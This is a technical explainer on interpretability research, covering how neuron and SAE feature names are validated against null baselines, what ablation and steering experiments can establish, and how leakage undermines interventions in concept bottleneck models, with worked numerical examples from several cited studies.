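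A random sample works poorly for rare concepts. If 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which picks images more often if they are likely to affect the correlation. To estimate this, they use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to score how well the name fits each image. They standardise this score and the neuron's activation, then multiply the two. They then weight each rating by p/q, where p is the image's probability in a uniform sample and q is its probability in theirs. An image that is ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much, so oversampling doesn't bias the result. This needed about 30 times fewer ratings for the same accuracy.

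Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a small trial. If one person rated all 10,000 images, we'd expect about 1,300 false lizards and only 9 true ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine ratings using Bayes' rule. If the prior probability of a lizard is 1% and two out of three people say yes, the probability rises to only 6%, although a majority vote would count the image as a lizard. If all three say yes, it rises to 75%. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

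Together, the two methods cut the cost of the full study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The study compared methods for naming neurons in two vision models. The best of these describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

One version of the method also uses SigLIP's score as the prior. If SigLIP mistakes desert for camels, as CLIP often mistakes context for a concept, the prior will bias the combined ratings toward the same error. Using SigLIP only to choose the images is safer, because a poor choice makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically bias it toward SigLIP's scores.

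### Reporting a score beside its best null

Chen proposes reporting each score alongside the highest score that any rule gets on the same test without using the name. A score is evidence for a name only if the right name beats that rule and a shuffled name does not. By this standard, the original fuzzing result is no evidence for the names, because it scored 0.838 and the best rule without them scored 0.969. This holds even though the language models may have read the names carefully.

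The right null depends on the claim.

| Claim | Null to report beside the score |
|---|---|
| The name describes this feature | A shuffled name, and the best rule that ignores names |
| The network learned this feature | The same analysis of a network with random weights |
| Training the SAE found this feature | An untrained SAE, or one with frozen parts |
| The feature matches a labelled concept | The best match from an untrained SAE of the same size |

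A result can pass one null test and fail another. For example, the feature for "papers" in a random network would easily pass a test against shuffled names, but it is no evidence of learning. The size of the gap between a result and its null also matters, so Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting it separately for each measure and repeating the comparison with several random seeds. Training one of their SAEs took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so most researchers who can train an SAE can also train a few frozen ones.

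*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that beating a random network is still a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may all pass it. The paper suggests additional nulls, such as partly trained networks or networks with only some layers randomised. If randomising only the later layers doesn't lower a feature's score, those layers can't be what makes the feature interpretable.

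## What an intervention can establish

A candidate concept can have an accurate name and still have no effect on the model's output. Researchers test for an effect by changing the candidate and observing what happens to the output, but the result is often weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where and how to intervene

Researchers can change the input, an activation or a concept score. Ghorbani and colleagues changed the input by cutting pieces out of photographs. A radiologist who corrects a bone-spur score in a bottleneck changes a concept score. Changing an activation tests a concept's direction itself. Researchers can change the input without having found the right direction, but it is hard to change only one concept in a photograph.

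There are four main ways to change an activation. In the table, the activation is (3, 1), concept A has the direction (1, 0) and concept B has the direction (0, 1).

| Intervention | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Removes A's contribution | (0, 1) |
| Set | Gives A a chosen value, here 1 | (1, 1) |
| Add | Pushes a fixed distance along A, here 2 | (5, 1) |
| Swap | Removes A and adds the same amount of B | (0, 4) |

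When an intervention sets a value, that value often comes from another input, and the intervention is then called patching. Steering usually means adding to the activation, and its results depend on how much is added. Ablation "has no strength to tune", which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses it to compare features from different training runs. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) avoids choosing a strength by swapping one object for another at the strength the first object already has in the image's activation. It then checks whether the model's answer mentions the second object.

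Ablating an SAE feature also requires the right baseline. In an earlier example, an SAE used a single feature to reconstruct the activation (3, 4.5) as (3.24, 4.32). Without that feature, the reconstruction is (0, 0). If we compared the output for (0, 0) with the output for the original activation, we would also attribute the effect of the reconstruction error to the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the reconstructions with and without the feature. Another solution is to subtract the feature's contribution from the original activation, which leaves (−0.24, 0.18).

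### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a model needs a candidate to produce an output. Steering tests whether more of the candidate is enough to produce it.

Suppose a classifier's camel score is the larger of its hump and sand activations, and both are 3 for a camel in the desert. Ablating the hump direction leaves the score at 3, although the classifier would have relied on the hump if the camel had been in a zoo. An ablation with no effect may therefore mean only that another direction can produce the same score. Steering has the opposite weakness. Adding the sand direction to the activation for a car park raises the camel score, but this does not show how the classifier recognises camels in zoos.

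Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a common version of this mistake. Researchers patch some components, see the behaviour change and conclude that they have found the only mechanism, when other components might be able to produce the same change. Necessity also depends on the input, so an average over many prompts can't tell us whether the model would have refused a particular prompt without the component. We can rerun that prompt with the component removed, but we still have to decide what to hold fixed and whether to let later layers compensate.

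Researchers don't always use "necessity" and "sufficiency" in the same way. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train classifiers with concept labels so that their concepts meet both conditions. They use "necessity" to mean that changing the representation of a concept absent from the input should not affect the output, and "sufficiency" to mean that the separate contributions of the concepts present should add up to the correct output. A concept that meets their necessity condition might still fail an ordinary ablation test.

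### Activations the model would never produce

Ablation and steering can create activations unlike any that real inputs produce. In the earlier example, the activation for chips was (3, 3), where the first number represents food and the second represents potatoes. Ablating food leaves (0, 3), which represents a potato that isn't food. Steering can move activations much further from real ones, and some experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

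Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small network in which this leads to the wrong conclusion. The network takes four numbers and computes

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5),

unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5),

unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d).

The network outputs "class A" if the three units sum to more than zero. Each class has two real activations. To steer from B to A, we add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

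```
            (a, b, c, d)           Unit 1   Unit 2   Unit 3   Score
Real A      (1, 0, 1, 0)            0.25     0        0       0.25
Real A      (0, 1, 1, 0)            0        0.5      0       0.5
Real B      (0, 0, 1, 0)            0        0        0       0
Real B      (0, 0, 1, 1)            0        0        0       0
Steered B   (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)     0        0        0.5     0.5
Steered B   (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)      0.25     0        0       0.25
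```

Steering works in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is zero for every real activation. Someone who looked only at the outputs would think they had learned how the network recognises class A. Moving the steered activations to the nearest mixture of real A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), brings the score back to 0. That point is the average of the two A activations, so this network doesn't recognise even the average of class A as A.

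Patching can cause the same problem with ordinary values. If the activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including steering with average differences and replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This does no harm if the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. But an edit that looks harmless in one context may alter the output in another, and nobody can test every context.

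Researchers can at least measure how far they move an activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering and patching in Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and differed in length by at most about 10%, similar to the ordinary variation between trials. Edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far but didn't have the same effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to real activations and steers along it rather than in a straight line.

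### Why a direction works in one context and not another

Even a well-chosen direction may have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) explains this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors.

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. For refusal, the 1s might go to "cannot" and "won't". The probability that the next token expresses the concept is then r · p.

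A small push v changes the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities, by about Jv. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The softmax function, which does the conversion, then changes the probabilities by about (diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv. Multiplying by r gives the change in the concept's probability:

Σ pᵢ rᵢ (Jv)ᵢ − (Σ pᵢ rᵢ)(Σ pᵢ (Jv)ᵢ).

This is the covariance between r and Jv when we draw tokens with probabilities p. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

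effect ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is low when the concept's tokens are either very unlikely or almost certain. The last, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second expresses the concept. A push that raises only that token's logit has an effect of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per unit. The table compares this with other pushes and with a context where the second token starts with a probability of 0.001.

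| Starting probability of the second token | Change in the three logits | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.49 | 0.46 | −0.80 | −0.18 |
| 0.3 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.46 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.001 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.001 |

The first and last rows have the same change in logits, but the effect is about 200 times smaller in the last. Someone who tested the direction in only one of these contexts would call it actionable in the first and inert in the last. Capacity falls along with responsiveness here because a push that changes only the logit of an unlikely token hardly changes the output. The formula holds only for small pushes, but a push of one full unit gives a similar result, raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.54 in the first context and from 0.001 to 0.003 in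 the last.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that expressed it and texts that didn't, and the difference between their average activations gave the steering direction. They then steered the models on 16,000 web passages and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. With low alignment, steering could make the concept less likely.

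The formula implies that a small factor makes for a small effect, so the direction of these results is no surprise. The experiments are informative because they show how much the factors vary in ordinary text:

- The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the available dimensions.
- While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.
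- The best direction for a concept in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers.

The effect of a push also depends on its position in the prompt. Shafran and Geva used a direction for green in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last word had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last word, even though "green" came seven positions earlier.

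These results were used to improve linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations. The improved version, called a causal probe, uses only the directions with the highest average capacity. This restriction raised the median steering score by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama, while the median accuracy of detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes must have relied partly on directions that were useful for detection but had little effect on the output. But causal probes often did no better than the simple difference between averages, so they aren't clearly the best way to steer.

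Hoang and colleagues found similar variation when they removed the same SAE feature from Gemma 2 2B in different contexts. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word, since that word differs each time. Even if we described such a feature accurately and the model depended on it, it might not give us a fixed direction for steering.

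### Controls

An effect is good evidence only if simpler explanations would not have produced it.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Any push this large has the same effect |
| Other features matched for activity | Removing any equally active feature does as much damage |
| The same discovery procedure on shuffled labels | The procedure finds effective directions even without a real concept |
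| A positive control, where the right answer is known | The test misses effects that exist |
| Measurements of other outputs | The change damages the model in general |

Ablation experiments need control features with similar activation strength, because removing a strongly active feature changes the model's activation more. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares the effects of removing features that respond to a single token and removing random features of similar strength at the same positions. Removing the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so strength alone can't explain the difference.

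*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) provides a positive control, a toy model whose true features are known. It measures side effects by dividing the drop in the target feature's output by the average movement of the others. If the target falls by 0.9 and the others move by 0.03, the ratio is 30. A ratio near 1 would mean that the intervention affected the other features about as much as the target. Knowing the true features also helps to catch mistakes in the experiment. The first version of the steering code assumed that every learned direction pointed the same way as the true feature, but some could point the opposite way.

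A method that discovers concepts without labels can't use shuffled labels as a control, but an untrained SAE or a network with random weights can serve a similar purpose.

### A clinical example

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to 11 Qwen and Gemma models. Their directions did depend on concept labels, which came from diagnosis codes that professional coders had assigned to 8,617 hospital discharge notes. The researchers grouped the codes into 17 chapters, such as circulatory diseases. For each chapter, they took the difference between the average SAE strengths of notes inside and outside it, and used the decoder to turn that difference into a direction.

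The models read a note and chose the chapter of the main diagnosis from 17 lettered options. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the correct chapter's direction at the last token and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They chose the layer and strength on half of the notes and reported results on the other half. They describe four controls:

- a random direction of the same length
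- the direction for a different chapter, in case any clinical push would help
- the direction that most directly raises the correct letter's logit, in case the chapter direction is only a shortcut to the letter
- directions built after shuffling the chapter labels

The table lists the eight models with a reported effect for random directions at the same layer and strength. Changes are in percentage points.

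| Model | Original probability | Chapter direction | Random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.9 | −2.5 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | −1.7 | +5.7 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.6 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
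| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.2 | −3.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

In the other three models, all from the Qwen family, the chapter direction raised the probability by 5.2 to 7.8 points. The evidence is good for Qwen but weak for Gemma. The confidence intervals for the increases in the two Gemma-3-27B models include zero, and in MedGemma-4B-it, random directions worked slightly better than the chapter direction. This may be because MedGemma's SAE was trained on a different version of the model.

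The last column can be misleading. For Gemma-3-4B-pt, a direction with no effect would have scored 3.5 of the 4.1 points, because the random directions did damage.

The control for a shortcut to the letter gave a clear result. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were almost at right angles to the letter directions (cosine 0.003), and adding the letter directions did not reproduce the effect. The other two controls provide weaker evidence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the wrong chapter's direction while three models wrote their own diagnoses, but they report only how it ranked. The correct chapter's direction did best, with 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, followed by random directions and then the wrong chapter's. They report no steering results for the shuffled labels, so we don't know how well their procedure would do without real diagnoses.

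The task's prompt pairs several chapter names with the wrong codes. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, the ICD-9 range for respiratory diseases. These errors make it less certain which letter was correct for some notes.

A null result needs checking because the intervention may have been too weak. In the study's written-diagnosis test, a push that had worked for a Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, compared with 12 for a random push. The push was too weak because Gemma's activations are much larger. A push scaled to them changed 118 answers.

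As in Shafran and Geva's experiments, being able to detect a concept did not guarantee being able to influence the output. The models' chapters were about equally easy to detect in nearly every layer. But in Qwen3-8B-Base, strengthening the push from weakest to strongest changed the probability of the correct letter by 28.3 points in some layers and only 2.2 in others.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the models use these directions to make decisions, noting that pushing the opposite way lowers the probability of the correct letter. But subtracting a fixed amount can push an activation well past zero, so it is not the same as ablation. The experiment is evidence that the directions are sufficient to shift the answer, at least in Qwen, but not that the models need them.

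### From "steering works" to "the model represents this concept"

Joshi and colleagues analyse such conclusions using a ladder of three kinds of question, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, the questions are whether an activation predicts refusal, whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, and whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had answered. Evidence that answers one question does not answer the next. The researchers examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

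Suppose that adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, and someone concludes that the model represents refusal along that direction. The argument needs several premises:

1. Adding the direction increases refusals.
2. Other pushes of the same size do not.
3. The direction stands for refusal and not for something else that leads to refusal.
4. The push works through the computation the model normally uses to refuse.
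5. The effect holds for prompts beyond those tested.

The steering experiment directly supports only the first. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) shows how several of the others can fail. The researchers studied function vectors, which are used to steer a model toward a task. A prompt for translating into Spanish, for example, might include ten English words with their translations. Averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over many such prompts gives a vector. The researchers add this vector to a prompt with the translations shuffled, to see whether the model performs the task anyway.

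The experiments covered translation in a Llama model and changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. The reference intervention copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the chosen layer and every later layer. Steering with the function vector worked, achieving 82% of the reference effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen.

In Llama, none of the four other directions of the same length reached more than 9%. But in Qwen, three other directions derived from the model's activations reached 61% to 67%, more than the function vector, while a random direction reached 18%. The Qwen result therefore can't support a claim about the function vector in particular. A comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed this.

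A direction can also represent a different concept from the one it is named after. A "refusal" direction might represent danger, which leads the model to refuse. Shih and colleagues tested for a similar confusion by changing which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them. Part of that effect was to favor particular words, regardless of which answer was correct.

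Successful steering does not identify a unique direction. If changes along some direction n never affect the output, then steering with v or v + n has the same effect, even though the two vectors may be far apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses this problem and tests it in Llama and Qwen models.

The premise about normal computation had the weakest support. If steering recreated the model's usual activation for the task, copying that activation from the correct prompt at the same layer should also work, but it achieved less than 2% of the reference effect in both models. The function vectors were also 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. When shortened to the length of that difference, they too achieved less than 2%. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one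 layer in each model, and the usual computation may be spread over several layers or tokens, but steering clearly can work without reproducing it.

Joshi and colleagues recommend testing whether a direction generalises to different kinds of prompts. They also suggest checking that its effects combine with the model's other computations as the concept should.

An experiment by Shih and colleagues comes much closer to supporting the full conclusion. They trained a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the model's activation but left the written text unchanged. If the activation represents the bit, the model should apply the next move to the changed value.

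It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. A push toward a fixed answer couldn't have produced this result, because the correct answer depended on the next move, which the edit didn't contain. In one version, blocking a single attention connection between the current state and the next removed 94% of the effect, which is evidence that the model needed that connection to use the edited bit.

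This test was possible because the researchers knew exactly how each move should change the state. For a discovered concept such as "legal language", nobody has a rule for what the next sentence should be.

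## Interventions on concept bottlenecks built without concept labels

A person can intervene on a concept bottleneck model by changing a concept score. Koh and colleagues built this into the standard test of such models, which replaces predicted concept scores with true values and plots task accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. If the final layer uses the concepts as their names suggest, the curve should rise.

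### The standard test

Researchers correct the concepts in random order or start with the most uncertain ones, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy on the 200 bird species from 67.3% to 76.8% for a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts, and from 72.4% to 96.9% for the paper's own model, LC-CBM.

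LC-CBM gains more because correcting one concept also changes its predictions for the others. It learns groups of images with similar concepts and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that an image belongs to each group. Suppose an image is equally likely to belong to either of two groups, and black wings and black throats each have a probability of 90% in the first group and 10% in the second. Confirming black wings raises the probability that the image belongs to the first group from 50% to 90%, and the probability that it shows a black throat from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

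The bird curves probably overstate how much a person could help. Because the labels are the same for every photograph of a species, a "true" value can reveal something that isn't visible in the photograph.

Inserting a concept's true value also requires choosing a number to represent it. Many bottlenecks pass on a raw score z, where the concept's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a probability of exactly 1 would need an infinite z. Koh and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of the model's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

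A discovered concept has no true value to insert during an intervention, because nobody can say whether a photograph shows "cluster 17". Researchers instead corrupt the concept scores, edit the weights of the final layer, borrow human annotations or treat a machine's labels as the truth.

### How a correct value can lower accuracy

Leakage can turn a correction into a mistake. Suppose a bottleneck recognises foxes from two concepts, "tail" and "orange fur", using

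fox score = 2 × tail + fur − 2,

and answers "fox" when the score is above zero. Its tail score has learned to detect foxes instead of tails.

| Photograph | True tail | Model's tail score | Fur | Fox score | Fox score with true tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, tail visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fox, tail hidden | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Ginger cat, tail visible | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
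| Grey rabbit, tail hidden | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2 |

The model first classifies all four photographs correctly. After someone corrects every tail score, it misses the second fox and calls the cat a fox, so accuracy falls to 50%. The corrections were all accurate, but the final layer had learned a large weight for a score that detected foxes, and the corrected score detects tails instead.

### Revealing concepts to a label-free model

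*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a November 2026 experiment that found this pattern in a label-free bottleneck. The experiment compared three models built on CLIP's image encoder, using concepts that GPT-3 wrote for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CLIP provided the "true" values by marking the images each concept applied to. The table shows accuracy after revealing concepts in random order.

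| Dataset | Model | None revealed | 10 revealed | 50 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (143 concepts) | Label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| | Yes-or-no bottleneck | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| | LC-CBM | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (892 concepts) | Label-free | 64.8% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| | Yes-or-no bottleneck | 62.0% | 62.6% | 64.0% |
| | LC-CBM | 65.5% | 65.9% | 67.5% |

The label-free model's final layer takes continuous scores as input, and these can carry much more information than a yes or no. This is a more likely reason for the fall than the machine-made labels, which can't fully explain it because the yes-or-no bottleneck also learned from CLIP's labels and still improved.

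A second test supports this. The researcher shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a photograph of a frog might get the labels for a ship, and retrained each model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. LC-CBM and the yes-or-no bottleneck both scored 1.0%. The label-free model scored 65.3%, so its accuracy depended little on what its concepts meant.

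The rising accuracy curves are weaker evidence than they appear, because the experiment compares how the models respond to CLIP's labels rather than to what the photographs show. If CLIP assigns the label "hooked beak" to hawks in general, revealing that label can raise accuracy even when the beak is out of view.

### Robots with known concepts

Artificial data can provide true values that don't depend on CLIP. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of robots from lists of body parts, such as a round head or pointed feet. A rule they chose determined whether each robot was a "Glorp" or a "Drent". They trained bottlenecks with several sets of concepts and then corrected the uncertain scores. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%.

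| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those a human annotator would list | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The annotator's list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

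The models in the last three rows use label-free bottlenecks, and correcting their concepts made all of them less accurate. With CLIP's labels, correcting one concept per robot lowered accuracy by 11 points, and correcting every uncertain concept left the model little better than chance.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded the models' own scores to yes or no, so that 0.9 became 1, for example. Rounding leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, yet accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the true values. In the fox example, rounding would do no harm, because the yes-or-no answer for the tail already separates foxes from other animals. In these models, useful information must lie in finer differences between scores, which any intervention erases. Part of the drop may also come from giving the final layer values it rarely received in training.

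The benchmark also separates leakage from the problem of missing concepts. The annotator's list was based on robots with only six of the ten types of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Interventions can only correct listed concepts, so even with all of them corrected, the bottleneck was right on 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. More elaborate bottlenecks, which pass extra information to the final layer, did not outperform the ordinary network either.

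The gain from corrections also depends on who makes them. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

The knees also show that changing the final layer's weights can improve accuracy before corrections while making the corrections less useful. The bottleneck could detect knees no better than chance, so forcing their weight to zero made it more accurate before any corrections. But the true rule depended on knees. With their weight at zero, correcting every concept gained only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

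The benchmark's second task measures whether checking concepts saves work. A model decides from a picture whether a completed Sudoku is valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It must be right 99% of the time on the boards it decides and leaves the rest to a person. On clear images, an ordinary bottleneck decided 79.8% of the boards without help, while the network without concepts decided 2.6%. Letting a person check up to three concepts on each undecided board raised the net saving to 81.9%, after subtracting the work of checking. Checking all 27 lowered it to 74.5%. The concepts here are the rules of the game, so the result is little evidence about discovered concepts, but it shows that checking more concepts can take more work than it saves.

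### A bottleneck that lets everything through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage results from how developers train these models. Training requires the score z_j to predict the concept c_j, so the score must contain all the information about the concept, but it can contain other information too. For example, the scores 2.1 and 2.3 could both mean "tail present", while the difference between them indicates whether the animal is a fox or a cat. In principle, a single score could encode the whole photograph and still predict the tail perfectly.

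If so, the usual way of inserting values is not well justified. Setting z_j to its 95th percentile is meant to indicate that there is a tail, but it also overwrites whatever else z_j encoded. Knowing that there is a tail also doesn't determine what value z_j should take.

Their solution is to penalise any information in the score beyond the concept's value. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The scores 2.1 and 2.3 then both move toward 3, which removes the difference between them. A weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. To intervene, a person replaces the score with the target.

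In a test of leakage with computer-generated pictures, the task was to recognise an object's shape from concepts that excluded the shape itself, the colours of the floor and walls, and the camera's orientation. The ordinary bottleneck predicted its listed concepts perfectly and recognised the shape 100% of the time. With a strong penalty, shape accuracy fell to 30.1%, which is probably close to what the listed concepts can support, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leaked information.

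Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about properties that were not on the list. The ordinary bottleneck's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. The penalty reduced that figure to zero.

The penalty reduced leakage much less on real photographs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 64 of GPT-3's concepts and measured leakage about the other 79. The ordinary bottleneck removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about those 79 concepts, and the one with the strongest penalty removed 17.6%, while accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The penalty still helped with corrections. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's errors, and the models with a low or medium penalty improved the most. Training with the penalty requires concept labels, so a label-free model would have to take its targets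 from CLIP and would inherit CLIP's mistakes.

### Inserting wrong values on purpose

A bottleneck can also carry information outside the concept's score. Concept embedding models, for instance, give each concept a list of numbers, and the final layer can use those numbers to make predictions without relying on whether the concept is present. Inserting wrong concept values helps detect this, because a model that doesn't use a concept's value won't become less accurate when that value is wrong.

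Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, insert both correct and incorrect values. We would expect the following results.

| What the final layer does | Correct values | Incorrect values |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the concept as named | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Bypasses the concept | Little change | Little change |
| Uses information leaked into the score | Accuracy can fall | Accuracy falls |

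Inserting incorrect values isn't enough to distinguish the first case from the last. If we replace each tail score s in the fox example with 1 − s, the model gets only one of the four photographs right. The model clearly relies on the score, but the score still isn't about tails. This limits what we can test for discovered concepts, because we can corrupt a score without concept labels, but to insert a correct value we have to know what it is.

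Huang and colleagues connect these tests to what they call representation integrity. They sort the filters in one layer of an image network into 16 groups that tend to be active together. Group coherence is high when the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept, and concept coverage is high when most of the filters relevant to a concept are in one group. The integrity score is the square root of their product. They also trained a bottleneck with an extra loss term that makes filters more similar within groups and less similar between them. On bird images, this bottleneck had a coherence of 0.858 and a coverage of 0.443, which gives an integrity score of 0.617. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.500 and a concept embedding model scored 0.362, although the embedding model predicted the concepts slightly more accurately than the other two models.

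The embedding model also gained less from correct values and lost less from incorrect ones than the bottleneck with the extra term, as we'd expect if it partly bypassed its concepts. The link with integrity is less convincing. On photographs of celebrities, the ordinary bottleneck had the lowest integrity of the three, but it responded to correct values at least as strongly as the bottleneck with the highest. Each result comes from a single training run, and Huang and colleagues describe the link as an association and not a measurement of leakage. The integrity score also needs concept labels.

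### Correcting only some of the concepts

A person using a bottleneck with hundreds of concepts will check only a few, and correcting only some of the errors can harm the prediction even when correcting all of them would not. Suppose the score for a class is 2a − 2b + 1, and both concepts are absent (a = b = 0), but the model predicts that both are present (a = b = 1). The two errors cancel, and the score is 1. Correcting a alone changes the score to −1, which is wrong. Correcting b too restores it to 1.

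Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied the effect of correcting concepts in bottlenecks with a side channel, an extra set of numbers that carries whatever the concepts miss. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that leaking information this way is harmless under two conditions. The side channel must contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the average squared error by any amount even when the first condition holds as nearly as we like and the second holds exactly. This happens because the final layer learned to combine the side channel with the model's mistaken concept scores, and a correction changes only the scores.

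They then trained models on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 human-labelled concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One existing remedy is to train the model to do well when all its concepts have their true values. This made full correction safe on average, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point where the model's average loss was higher than with no corrections at all. A new penalty reduced this to 51.4%. It applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss:

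max(loss after the correction − loss before it, 0).

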